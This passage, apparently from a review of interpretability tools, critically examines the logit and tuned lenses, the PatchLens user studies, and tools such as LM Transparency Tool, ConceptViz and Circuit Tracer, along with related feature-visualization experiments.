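PatchLens uses the raw logit lens, which comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. The lens applies the model's final step, Softmax(LN(h)W), to an activation h from an earlier layer, which in effect assumes that the remaining layers will add nothing.

This assumption can fail badly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the raw lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token at that position.

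Their alternative, the tuned lens, calculates Softmax(LN(Mh + b)W). Each layer has its own matrix M and vector b, which are trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. In the toy model from the first section, the stream after head A is (2, 0.5), and the raw lens gives Paris 0.74. Head B always adds (0, 1), so a tuned lens could leave the stream as it is and add b = (0, 1). The total is (2, 1.5), which gives Paris its correct final probability of 0.57.

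Lincroft and colleagues rejected fitted lenses partly because somebody has to fit one for each model, whereas the raw lens works on any model that NDIF hosts. For the small Gemma model in the first section, M would contain 2,560 × 2,560 numbers for each of 34 layers, or about 223 million in total. Fitting may take less work than this suggests, because Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses for only 250 steps, and a lens they fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chatbot based on LLaMA. PatchLens lists both base and chat versions of models, which could often share a lens.

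They also argue that the raw lens is the model's own operation, while a fitted lens adds a step that beginners would have to learn about. This is only half true, since the model never applies its final step to a layer-20 activation. A better argument for the raw lens is that a lens trained to match the final answer can show words that the model hasn't computed yet. If someone fitted the toy lens only to prompts about the Eiffel Tower, it would learn to add both heads' usual output, (2, 1), to the starting vector. The display would show "Paris" before either head had run.

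The choice between the raw lens and the tuned lens matters most on the left side of the grid, which shows the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) calls the raw lens's top words in these layers hard to trust. The tuned lens's top words there are mostly very common tokens, and the paper's checks suggest that this reflects what the layers contain.

A user may also skip a cell that would have changed the answer, because the raw lens can be slow to show a word, as it was with the state names in Zahedi and colleagues' viewer. PatchLens helpfully warns users about the raw lens's limits next to the readings, but users can't tell from the warning which cells have wrong readings.

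### Two groups of philosophy students

The design grew out of the workshop in which thirteen philosophy students struggled to connect a heatmap with the model. Several asked for a more direct, token-by-token display, and the words and arrows in the grid are meant to give them one. Several also wanted to do more than look. One called the logit lens "only a partial view", and some described, unprompted, a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows.

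The students were also confused that the model predicts a next token at every position, and discussing this took up much of the session. PatchLens now includes an explanation of this before the first experiment.

Some of the students who had been most confident that they could explain how models produce text became less confident. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as the students correcting an inflated view of their own knowledge. That is plausible, since the same students were making competent observations, but the workshop had no test to distinguish such a correction from confusion.

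The team then gave the first complete version to ten philosophy students from a later year of the same summer school. The students had two hours, a worksheet and a short introduction from an instructor. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. Their scores averaged 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68, and ranged from 32.5 to 75.

The students could use the controls but needed outside help to know what to do next, so the team built a walkthrough into the tool. The team also fixed a bug with spaces at the end of prompts. An extra space can change which token the model predicts, and two students had lost confidence in the tool after it gave misleading results.

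The team turned down two requests. It kept the grid dense, although two students found the screen crowded, so that users could see a prediction develop across all the layers at once. It also did not let users patch several cells together, which would have helped with cases like "Nobel Peace" but made each result harder for a beginner to interpret.

### A gap of 1.22 questions

For the trial, Lincroft and colleagues used Prolific to recruit people who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how these tools work. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens with its guided tutorial or to Transformer Explainer, which had outperformed a blog post and a video in Cho and colleagues' experiment. The median session, including the surveys, lasted 54 minutes. After exclusions, 32 people remained in the PatchLens group and 29 in the Transformer Explainer group.

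| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | No |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 | Yes |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | No |
| Objectives where self-rating exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Not tested |

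PatchLens users scored an average of 1.22 questions lower than Transformer Explainer users on the thirteen-question quiz, with a 95% confidence interval from -2.78 to 0.34. The interval includes zero, so the tools may be equally good. But Transformer Explainer could also have an advantage of almost three questions, which would be large on a quiz of this length. The clearest finding is that PatchLens is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about a third of a question.

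The study had an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the true difference were 2.20 questions, but only about a one-in-three chance if it were 1.22. The detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.22 would take (2.20 / 1.22)², or about 3.3, times as many people, which is roughly 200.

To show that the tools were equally good, the researchers would have had to decide in advance on the largest difference that wouldn't matter. If they had set that limit at one question, the whole interval would need to lie between -1 and 1, but it extends far beyond that. Lincroft and colleagues rightly claim neither a difference nor equality.

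Their comparison of the gap with the quiz's standard error of measurement, 1.53 questions, is less convincing. That error is how far one person's score is likely to be from their true level, and averaging over about 30 people reduces it to about 0.28. The confidence interval already includes this noise, so the comparison gives no further reason to discount the gap.

Before they started, Transformer Explainer users were more interested in learning about AI, while PatchLens users followed more AI news and used AI tools more often. When Lincroft and colleagues adjusted for such imbalances, the gap grew slightly, to 1.28 questions. The adjustment can't rule out other differences, such as how much people already knew, because nobody took the quiz beforehand.

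Putting the six excluded participants back reduced the gap to 0.54. The reported averages imply that the four people excluded from the PatchLens group scored at least 8.5 on average, well above the rest of their group. Three of them had changed their answers about their AI background until they qualified for the study, so they may not have been the beginners it was meant to test. Excluding them was sensible, but the size of the change shows that the result is sensitive to a few participants' scores.

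### Can the quiz explain the result?

Lincroft and colleagues read their result as "evidence about what such an instrument measures". They think a quiz takes its vocabulary from a particular curriculum, so it can miss an idea that people learned in other words. The best example is the question whose answers refer to the model's "weights", a term the PatchLens tutorial never uses. Without that question, the gap falls from 1.22 to 0.91.

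The quiz also couldn't reward the main thing that PatchLens adds, because the researchers limited the questions to what either tool could teach.

But their explanation goes beyond the evidence. The "weights" question accounts for only a quarter of Transformer Explainer users' lead. Those users also did better on a question in everyday language, about whether a chatbot without web access looks up its answers or generates them. The researchers wrote the quiz alongside the PatchLens tutorial, so any bias in the choice of topics would probably have helped PatchLens.

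The result would look much the same if PatchLens taught the shared topics less well, and on some topics there is a plausible reason why it might. For example, one of the larger gaps was on why models can take in only a limited amount of text. Transformer Explainer shows a table of attention scores between every pair of tokens, which makes it easier to see why longer text requires more calculation.

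It isn't clear how much either tool taught. Both groups scored well above the 3.25 expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI at least several times a week and may have known some of the answers beforehand. The trial had no group without a tutorial, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Google's explorables showed how much such a group can change the interpretation of the scores. The trial also can't show whether interactive tools are better than reading, because both tools are interactive.

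Asking people to predict the result of a drag would be a better test of PatchLens. For example, participants could look at the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum grids and say what the model would answer if they moved the layer-20 cell for "The" instead of the one for "Tower". "The" comes before the landmark, so its activation is identical in both prompts and the patch can't change anything. Someone who understood the highlighted area would know this without running the model. The comparison could be a version of PatchLens with patching turned off, which, unlike Transformer Explainer, would have the same model, grid and tutorial style.

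### More prompts, no higher scores

The groups differed most in the prompts they typed. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts outside the tutorial's examples, 78 of them written from scratch. Transformer Explainer users ran 27, of which they wrote one from scratch. This was a clear success for a tool meant to encourage exploration, though the two tools had different starting conditions.

PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example on the screen. The PatchLens tutorial also suggests that users try a prompt of their own in each unit, so some of the difference in behaviour comes from people following instructions. Lincroft and colleagues argue that because both tools accept any text, the important difference is which questions each tool has shown people how to ask.

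The prompts users wrote support this. Many PatchLens users kept the form of an example and changed its content. Three adapted the example about a favourite colour, for instance to ask about a pet, and fourteen made their own arithmetic patterns. One took the idea of a unit that contradicts basic arithmetic and applied it to language, with a prompt that began "Cats are made up of small mice." In the Transformer Explainer group, 26 of the 27 prompts only added words to the default sentence.

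Keeping a prompt's form fixed and changing its content is a reasonable way to run a controlled experiment, but the group that did this far more often did not score higher. The groups differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether writing prompts was useless. The researchers logged what each person ran, so they could check whether people in the PatchLens group who wrote more prompts knew more.

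The counts also cover prompts rather than patches, so they don't measure how often beginners used patching, the feature that makes PatchLens unusual. One participant spent a long time dragging and then said, "I don't think I got it to work."

### Effort and confidence

PatchLens users reported lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8 (p = 0.009). In a random pair with one user from each group, the PatchLens user was 38 percentage points more likely to have given the lower rating than the higher one. Mental demand was one of four measures of people's experience, and the difference remains significant when the p-value is multiplied by four to correct for this (p = 0.036). The groups did not clearly differ in their ratings of usability, engagement or ease of following the explanations, and PatchLens's usability score of 59.1 was below the benchmark.

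People may have found PatchLens less demanding than Transformer Explainer because it covered easier material. Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and equations, while PatchLens teaches almost no technical terms beyond "token" and next-token prediction. The lower demand is surprising for a tool that asks beginners to edit a model's activations, but it is weak evidence about how demanding it is to drag cells.

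PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, but scored slightly lower. To compare ratings with scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%, so that 3 out of 5 became 50%. PatchLens users' self-ratings were higher than their accuracy on six of the nine learning objectives, while Transformer Explainer users' self-ratings were higher on only one.

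The conversion, which the researchers use only for display, ignores guessing. Someone who knows nothing and honestly chooses the lowest rating gets 0% for confidence but about 25% for accuracy, and so appears underconfident. Correcting for guessing lowers accuracy from 57% to about 43% for PatchLens and from 67% to about 56% for Transformer Explainer. The average self-ratings convert to 61% and 58%, respectively. On these figures, Transformer Explainer users judged themselves about right overall and PatchLens users were overconfident. However, someone who chooses 3 out of 5 may not mean 50%, and the ratings hardly differed between the groups.

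In both groups, people who rated themselves higher still tended to score higher on the quiz, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer. It was less clear whether people could tell which topics they understood, partly because 15 of the 61 gave the same rating for every topic.

### Interface or material?

Participants also wrote short comments on what had confused them. Among PatchLens users, 34% mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. Jargon or missing background knowledge drew complaints from 9% of PatchLens users and 45% of Transformer Explainer users. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that showing a model's internals moves the difficulty from the material to the interface.

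That would be good news, since a better design can fix an interface. But PatchLens users could hardly complain about technical terms, because the tutorial had left them out. Their most common difficulty was understanding what the rows, layers, cells or values meant, which troubled 38% of them, compared with 24% of the other group. The researchers count this as part of the interface, but a person who doesn't know what a cell stands for has not understood what an activation is, which is what PatchLens was built to teach.

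The comments are weak evidence either way. They averaged about 15 words, and two researchers who sorted them independently often disagreed before reaching agreement through discussion. Some difficulties seem to have been temporary, since 19% of PatchLens users said the tool became easier with practice, against 3% of the other group. Lincroft and colleagues suggest teaching the architecture before patching, so that people have the vocabulary before they see the grid.

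## Tools for researchers: LM Transparency Tool, ConceptViz and Circuit Tracer

The PatchLens tutorial gives beginners a prompt and suggestions for where to look. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour has no such help, and a large model can have thousands of attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. LM Transparency Tool, ConceptViz and Circuit Tracer narrow down where to look before the researcher tests anything.

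Huang and colleagues found that most interfaces serve experts, based on 11 examples, only three of which are for lay users. The ratio is rough, because they picked examples to illustrate a range of designs and left out teaching tools such as Transformer Explainer. Their classification of the interfaces by purpose is more informative. Only two of the 11, including Circuit Tracer, are meant to help users understand a model's mechanisms. The three for lay users have other aims, such as letting people see and change what a chatbot has inferred about them.

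### Tracing "Mary" back to an attention head

LM Transparency Tool, from Meta, starts with a prediction and works backwards. Suppose a researcher wants to know why GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes the clicks this would take.

The researcher enters the sentence and clicks the triangle above the last token. The tool then draws a graph of the residual stream, keeping only the attention connections and MLPs that mattered most for this prediction. Clicking a line between two token positions shows the head most responsible for that connection and the importance of the other heads in the layer.

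Selecting a head opens two maps. One shows its attention weights, and the other shows how much each token contributed through the head. The contributions sum to the head's overall importance instead of to 1, so a head can have a striking attention pattern but an almost blank contribution map, in which case the researcher can ignore it for this prediction.

The tool also lists the words that the head promotes and suppresses, which it finds by applying the logit lens to the head's output alone. If the head copies the name, "Mary" should be near the top of the list of promoted words. Clicking an MLP shows the neurons that contributed most, which may not be the most active ones.

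The tool decides what belongs in the graph using a method from *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024). It runs the model once and stores all the vectors. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum, so the tool can score each term by its closeness to the total. It measures a vector's length by adding up the absolute values of its entries. A term's closeness is the length of the total minus the distance from the term to the total, or zero if that is negative. The term's importance is its closeness divided by the combined closeness of all the terms.

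In the toy model from the first section, the stream after head A is (2, 0.5), with length 2.5. Head A's output, (2, 0), is 0.5 away from the stream, so its closeness is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The starting vector, (0, 0.5), is 2 away, so its closeness is 0.5. Head A therefore has an importance of 0.8 and the starting vector 0.2. The program starts at the top of the last position, keeps every term whose importance is above a threshold, moves down to the vectors those terms came from, and repeats. It does this without rerunning the model, whereas patching needs a new run for every component it tests.

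However, this score doesn't measure the effect on the answer. Suppose another head adds (-1, 0) to the toy stream, which lowers the probability of Paris from 0.74 to 0.51. The total is now (1, 0.5), with a length of 1.5, and the new head's output is 2.5 away from it. Its closeness is 1.5 - 2.5 = -1, which counts as zero, so the head disappears from the graph. Real heads seldom point exactly against the stream, but one that mostly cancels what is already there will tend to score low, even though an ablation would reveal its effect.

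The graph can also include heads that aren't specific to the task. On sentences like the one about Mary, Ferrando and Voita found that the method mostly selected heads that earlier researchers had identified by patching, but it also selected several others on nearly every sentence. They filtered out these extra heads by comparing the results with those for sentences containing three different names, where the model doesn't have to work out which name to repeat. A researcher who looked at only the first graph could mistake such general-purpose heads for part of the mechanism that picks "Mary".

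The prompts being compared have to be chosen well. In another test, GPT-2 Small had to fill in a later year in sentences saying that something lasted from, for example, 1732 to 17__. Comparing these with sentences whose first year ended in 01 made little difference to which heads seemed important, because the model still needed a number above 01. Using 00 instead made the heads that compare numbers stand out. Ferrando and Voita take this as a sign that patching is fragile. But they found the difference with their own method, so the problem affects any method that compares two prompts.

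### What the hundredfold speed-up compares

Tufanov and colleagues say the tool is 100 times faster than typical alternatives that use patching. The figure comes from Ferrando and Voita, who found a circuit for the task with the names in 5 seconds, using 50 examples. ACDC's developers had reported that their program, which finds circuits automatically by patching, took 8 minutes for the same task on one graphics processor, or 96 times as long.

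This compares the running times of two algorithms and leaves out the time people spend reading the results. If a researcher studied each circuit for half an hour, extracting and studying it would take about 30 minutes instead of 38, a saving of 21%. The gain is much larger for someone who wants circuits for thousands of predictions, but that person would use a script rather than an interactive tool.

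The two programs also produce different kinds of evidence, because ACDC changes the model's activations and measures the effect, while the faster method only reads activations from an ordinary run. That method is faster partly because it skips these interventions. Tufanov and colleagues describe no controls for ablating or patching, so a researcher who suspects that a head matters would have to test it in other software, such as Transpector or a notebook.

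They also say the visual interface speeds up inspection and helps researchers form hypotheses. Both claims are plausible, but the paper reports no user study.

### Looking up "plant" among 426,000 features

ConceptViz (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a concept instead of a prediction. It searches the features of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. Each of the model's 26 layers has a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. The feature descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features. GPT-4o-mini wrote them by summarising the text that activated each feature most.

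In one example, an expert types "plant" and ConceptViz suggests a more specific query about plants, cultivation and agriculture. It then uses a text embedding model to turn the query and every feature description into lists of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. ConceptViz ranks the layers by how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches each contains, and the expert picks layer 4. On a map of that layer's features, the expert zooms in on a cluster about the environment and finds feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

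In the next view, users can check this description against real text. The view plots each sample by how strongly it activates the feature and how well it matches the description. One sample activates the feature strongly but matches the description poorly because it uses "plant" to mean a factory. The feature therefore responds at least partly to the word itself, which a user who saw only the description would have missed.

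Finally, the expert steers the model with this feature while it continues "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Strengthening the feature makes the text more about plants, and weakening it shifts the text towards feelings and surroundings. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but it doesn't test the more interesting question of whether the feature represents the word "plant" or the living thing, because a garden already suggests vegetation. Steering a sentence about factory workers would be a better test, and adding a random direction of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the text.

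The expert in a second example made a better attempt to disprove an idea. Feature 9638 seemed to be about heroes, but it responded to Harry Potter and not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that it was specific to characters from entertainment franchises. It might instead respond to modern characters in general, but that would be easy to check in the same view. Few students in the experiments on simulations looked for evidence that could disprove their ideas.

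### What distance on the map means

ConceptViz's map places two features close together if GPT-4o-mini described them in similar terms, but their directions in Gemma's activation space and their effects on the output may be very different. If a description is wrong, the feature will be in the wrong place on the map, and the search will probably miss it.

Flattening the map to two dimensions adds a second distortion, because it can't preserve all the distances between points in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, four descriptions may all be equally different from one another, but at most three points on a flat screen can be the same distance apart. If the program draws the four as a square, the pairs on the diagonals look 41% further apart than the pairs along the sides.

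ConceptViz arranges its map of features with UMAP, which links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours and tries to keep linked points together. Features that are very close on the map therefore usually have similar descriptions, but longer distances mean much less. A cluster twice as far away isn't twice as different, and a wide gap between clusters may come from the layout process. Li and colleagues say that UMAP preserves overall structure as well as local relationships, which is too strong if users take it to mean they can compare distances across the map.

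The map is good for browsing because users can find related features without knowing what to search for. But researchers should compare the texts that activate two features, and the effects of steering each one, before concluding that the features do similar things.

### Twelve students and no comparison group

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. Three had worked on AI explainability. After 20 minutes of training, each student had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then had another 20 minutes to explore a topic of their choice, aiming to find and check at least one meaningful feature.

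The students then rated ten statements on a five-point scale and gave interviews. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and willingness to use the system again. The map scored 4.50 for helping people understand how features were distributed. One student noticed that it sometimes failed to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

The study had no comparison group, and the researchers do not report how long participants took to find the feature for negative emotions or whether they chose a good one. The results show that people with relevant experience liked the system after using it for an hour. They do not support the claim that it helps researchers build "more accurate mental models", since participants did not have to predict what a feature would do.

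ConceptViz already scores how well each feature's description matches the query, so a follow-up study could easily give half the participants a ranked list instead of the map.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Circuit Tracer combines the other two tools' approaches by tracing a prediction back through features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In one example, they examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

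MLPs are hard to trace because each neuron can respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a large dictionary of features that imitates the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

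Next, they build a simplified model for this one prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization scaling at their ordinary values, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. The simplified model gives the same output as Haiku on the prompt, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions. If one feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to another has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. If two other features contribute 1 and -0.5, the total is 2.

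These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the answer, directly or indirectly. A user can then click on a feature to see which texts activate it and which nodes it connects to, and can group related features.

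In the sum, features for the final digits, 6 and 9, feed into features for a total ending in 5. A separate path estimates the total at around 92. The two paths combine near the end to give 95. The graph describes the simplified model, which may reach the same answer differently from Haiku, so this is a hypothesis about Haiku.

### What happened without the 6

To test the hypothesis, Ameisen and colleagues changed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself, setting each feature to the negative of its usual value. When they suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, Haiku confidently answered 98. When they suppressed those for the final digit of 59, it answered 91. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number disrupted the estimate of the total but did not affect the path for the final digit.

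This is good evidence that Haiku works out the final digit and the rough size separately. Someone who had studied the graph could have predicted that losing a final digit would produce another number in the nineties, but probably not which one. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself to get a final digit of 8. By the same reasoning, removing the 9 should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. The researchers rightly warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

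The team first labelled the addition features by looking at texts that activated them, which led to some mistakes. They thought one feature responded to totals ending in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct such errors by plotting each feature on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for totals ending in 5 makes diagonal stripes on this grid, while one for numbers ending in 6 and 9 makes regularly spaced dots.

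This grid is the best case for spatial layout among these tools, because it makes two easily confused features look obviously different. But it requires listing every relevant input. Nobody can draw such a grid for features about refusing harmful requests, and the researchers expect their labels for those features to be worse.

The interventions also don't settle how the model adds. In a later review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show separate features for particular pairs of digits. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they may break a smooth structure into many pieces. Haiku could handle final digits and rough size separately without having anything like the lookup table in the graph.

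### How much the graph leaves out

The transcoder's error terms affect other nodes, but the graph can't show where they come from. In one example from a small 18-layer research model, error terms supplied 20% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call the remaining share, here 80%, the completeness score. When they traced influence all the way back from the answer, 61% reached the words of the prompt and 39% ended at error terms.

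The second score is lower because errors accumulate along a route. If errors supply 20% of the input at each step, features explain 64% of a route with two steps and 51% of a route with three. With a separate transcoder for each layer instead of the cross-layer transcoder, completeness hardly changed, at 78%, but only 37% of the influence reached the prompt. Routes through the separate transcoders tend to be longer, which probably explains most of the difference.

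Pruning makes the graph easier to read but leaves out more of the computation. The table shows the results for a prompt about an acronym, with the removed nodes counted as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 87% |
| 0.90 | 137 | 83% |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 27 | 58% |

The default setting produces a manageable graph of 55 nodes but loses 30% of the input that matters. The simplified diagrams in the paper leave out even more, and the researchers did not measure how much. The problem is far worse for some prompts. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why it refused.

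The graph also leaves out why the model attends to particular tokens, because attention is frozen. On "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it connects the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that earlier token. Transpector's attention views, which can help a user find an induction head, suit this question better.

Neuronpedia has since added a version that helps fill this gap. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs that also divide attention into features, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Clicking one of these features shows which pairs of other features made it attend from one position to another. At launch, this worked on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.

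Errors and frozen attention also limit the predictions that a graph can support. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by how strongly one influenced the other in the graph, then by how much ablating the first changed the second. The two rankings had a fairly good correlation of 0.72. But when they changed an activation in both the simplified model and the real one, the results were similar one layer later and then diverged. A user could therefore read the graph perfectly and still make poor predictions about effects many layers away.

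They tested particular hypotheses more leniently, usually changing whole groups of features at once, trying several ranges of layers and using the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group matters at all. It is less useful for judging whether the graph gives the right size for an effect, or whether a user could have chosen the right layers in advance.

### Grouping features by hand or by program

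Other researchers can use the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, with a website on Neuronpedia for exploring the graphs. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review.

One of the graphs shows how Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas activate features for saying "Austin", but shortcuts also go straight from Dallas to Austin. A heatmap like the one in Zahedi and colleagues' viewer could show both words without showing the model's two routes between them.

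Reaching such a simple summary takes work. For example, the acronym prompt has three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so a researcher would combine them. Which features belong together depends on the question, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automated method that could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post about the Dallas graph, describes how its author printed out activations and annotated them by hand for several days.

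Working that closely with a graph may well build intuition, but it's a poor use of time if a program can do the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the features' descriptions and asked it to group them. On two-step questions about capitals, the model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people.

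That is impressive for such a simple method, although the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for. They also had the program annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and used another language model to choose which ones a person should look at. Their work is close to Kopel's second aim, to "industrialise" the search for circuits, which would also give researchers less practice at working through graphs by hand.

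Another approach keeps people involved and makes their experiments easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an interface where users define their own groups, draw connections between them and intervene on a whole group at once. The interface is meant to help academic researchers iterate quickly, which is much like Kopel's original argument for Transpector.

### Does the display help more than a notebook?

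These tools have better evidence behind them than most of the teaching tools, but it is evidence that they help with research rather than learning. When an intervention confirms a mechanism that researchers found with a tool, the tool has helped with their research. As with Zahedi and colleagues' viewer, this doesn't show that the tool works better than code. Ameisen and colleagues evaluate their features and graphs in detail, but they don't compare researchers with and without the interface.

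Work by other groups supports the approach. According to Lindsey and colleagues, EleutherAI wrote its own library for attribution graphs, and the AI company Goodfire built a version for internal use. These replications reproduced many of the original findings. Since the groups used different software, the findings probably depend more on the method of calculating the graphs than on any particular display.

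Goodfire's work also shows that a new method can change how researchers understand a mechanism. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes a range of years, the same task on which Ferrando and Voita compared attention heads. Its graphs contained features that favour larger numbers, as expected, and one that favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey and colleagues note that this account differs somewhat from the circuit researchers had found earlier by patching. People who learned the mechanism from different tools might therefore make different predictions.

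Notebooks have also become easier to use. Lin and colleagues write that, with the best AI models, building an interpretability tool or starting a research project often takes a few dollars and a well-written prompt. They also list InterpKit, a package in which a single command can create a steering direction and compare the model's outputs with and without it. A fair test today would compare the visual tool with a notebook used alongside an AI coding assistant, a much stronger alternative than the notebooks available when Transpector came out.

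Circuit Tracer would suit such a test because its parts are separate. Its project page lists three functions: calculating a graph, displaying it and intervening on its features. An experimenter could give every researcher the same graph data and intervention commands, but let only half of them use the display. Both groups would have an hour to study a behaviour that was new to them.

The experimenter would need to know the results of, say, 20 interventions that the researchers had not seen, but not the correct explanation. How accurately and quickly the researchers predicted those results would show whether seeing the graph helps them understand the model or just makes the work more pleasant.

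## Experiments in which people misread or over-trusted the display

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can predict the results of interventions they haven't seen, using an image-recognition network rather than a transformer. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, they showed people pictures of what one unit in the network responds to, then asked how covering part of a photograph would affect that unit. The pictures improved people's predictions only slightly.

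### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

The network, InceptionV1, sorts photographs into categories. Each of its units has an activation, a number that measures how strongly the unit responds to an image. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can run a program that starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting image can look like something very specific, such as a dog's eye. Supporters of this method believe these images isolate the cause of a unit's response better than photographs do, because a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always includes the rest of the dog.

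Participants saw nine reference pictures for a unit and two copies of a photograph that activates it strongly. A plain square covered a different part of each copy, and participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more. The researchers placed the two squares where they reduced the activation most and least, which made the choice as easy as possible for squares of that size. Random guessing would be right half the time.

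People were right 60% of the time without reference pictures and 67% of the time with the generated pictures (68% in the paper's abstract). Those who saw ordinary photographs that activate the unit did about as well as those who saw the generated pictures. Each person completed 18 trials, so the pictures added about one correct answer per person.

The group that saw no pictures knew nothing about the units but still scored 60%, better than chance, probably because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible gives 63%. Without this group, the 67% could have been mistaken for a modest understanding of the units. A test of an activation explorer needs the same comparison, since people can often guess from the text alone which word matters.

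Lack of effort or expertise doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants. Scores depended more on which unit was being tested. People did well on a unit that seems to respond to yellow and black, but worse than chance on another, where something led them to the wrong answer fairly consistently.

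In an earlier experiment, the same group asked people which of two different images activates a unit more. Photographs helped them more than generated pictures did, but that advantage disappeared when the question was about the effect of covering part of an image. So a display can be better for recognising what activates a unit without being better for predicting the effect of an intervention.

This experiment comes close to directly testing intuition as the first section defined it, but only for people who look at a display. Participants couldn't move the squares and watch the activation change, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a very similar task with 191 people to evaluate a newer way of generating the pictures, also on an image network.

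There may be no published test in which people predict the behaviour of a language model's features. Researchers sometimes have other language models make the predictions instead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model writes a description of a feature, and another uses it to predict whether the feature responds to a given text. This is a useful check on the description, but it measures how well a language model can use the description, not how well a person can, and it involves no intervention.

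The image task would be easy to adapt for people. They could read a feature's examples, then choose which of two words in a new sentence would reduce the feature's activation more if deleted.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Examples that share an obvious pattern can still mislead people. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of neurons in BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer and treated each number as a neuron.

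They first ranked 164,246 questions from Quora by the value of neuron 221. The top questions included some about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On this evidence, the neuron responds to song titles, or perhaps to questions of that form.

Next, they ranked 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia by the same neuron. The top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940 and talks about a new stadium for the English football club Everton. None had anything to do with songs, and the neuron now seemed to respond to historical events.

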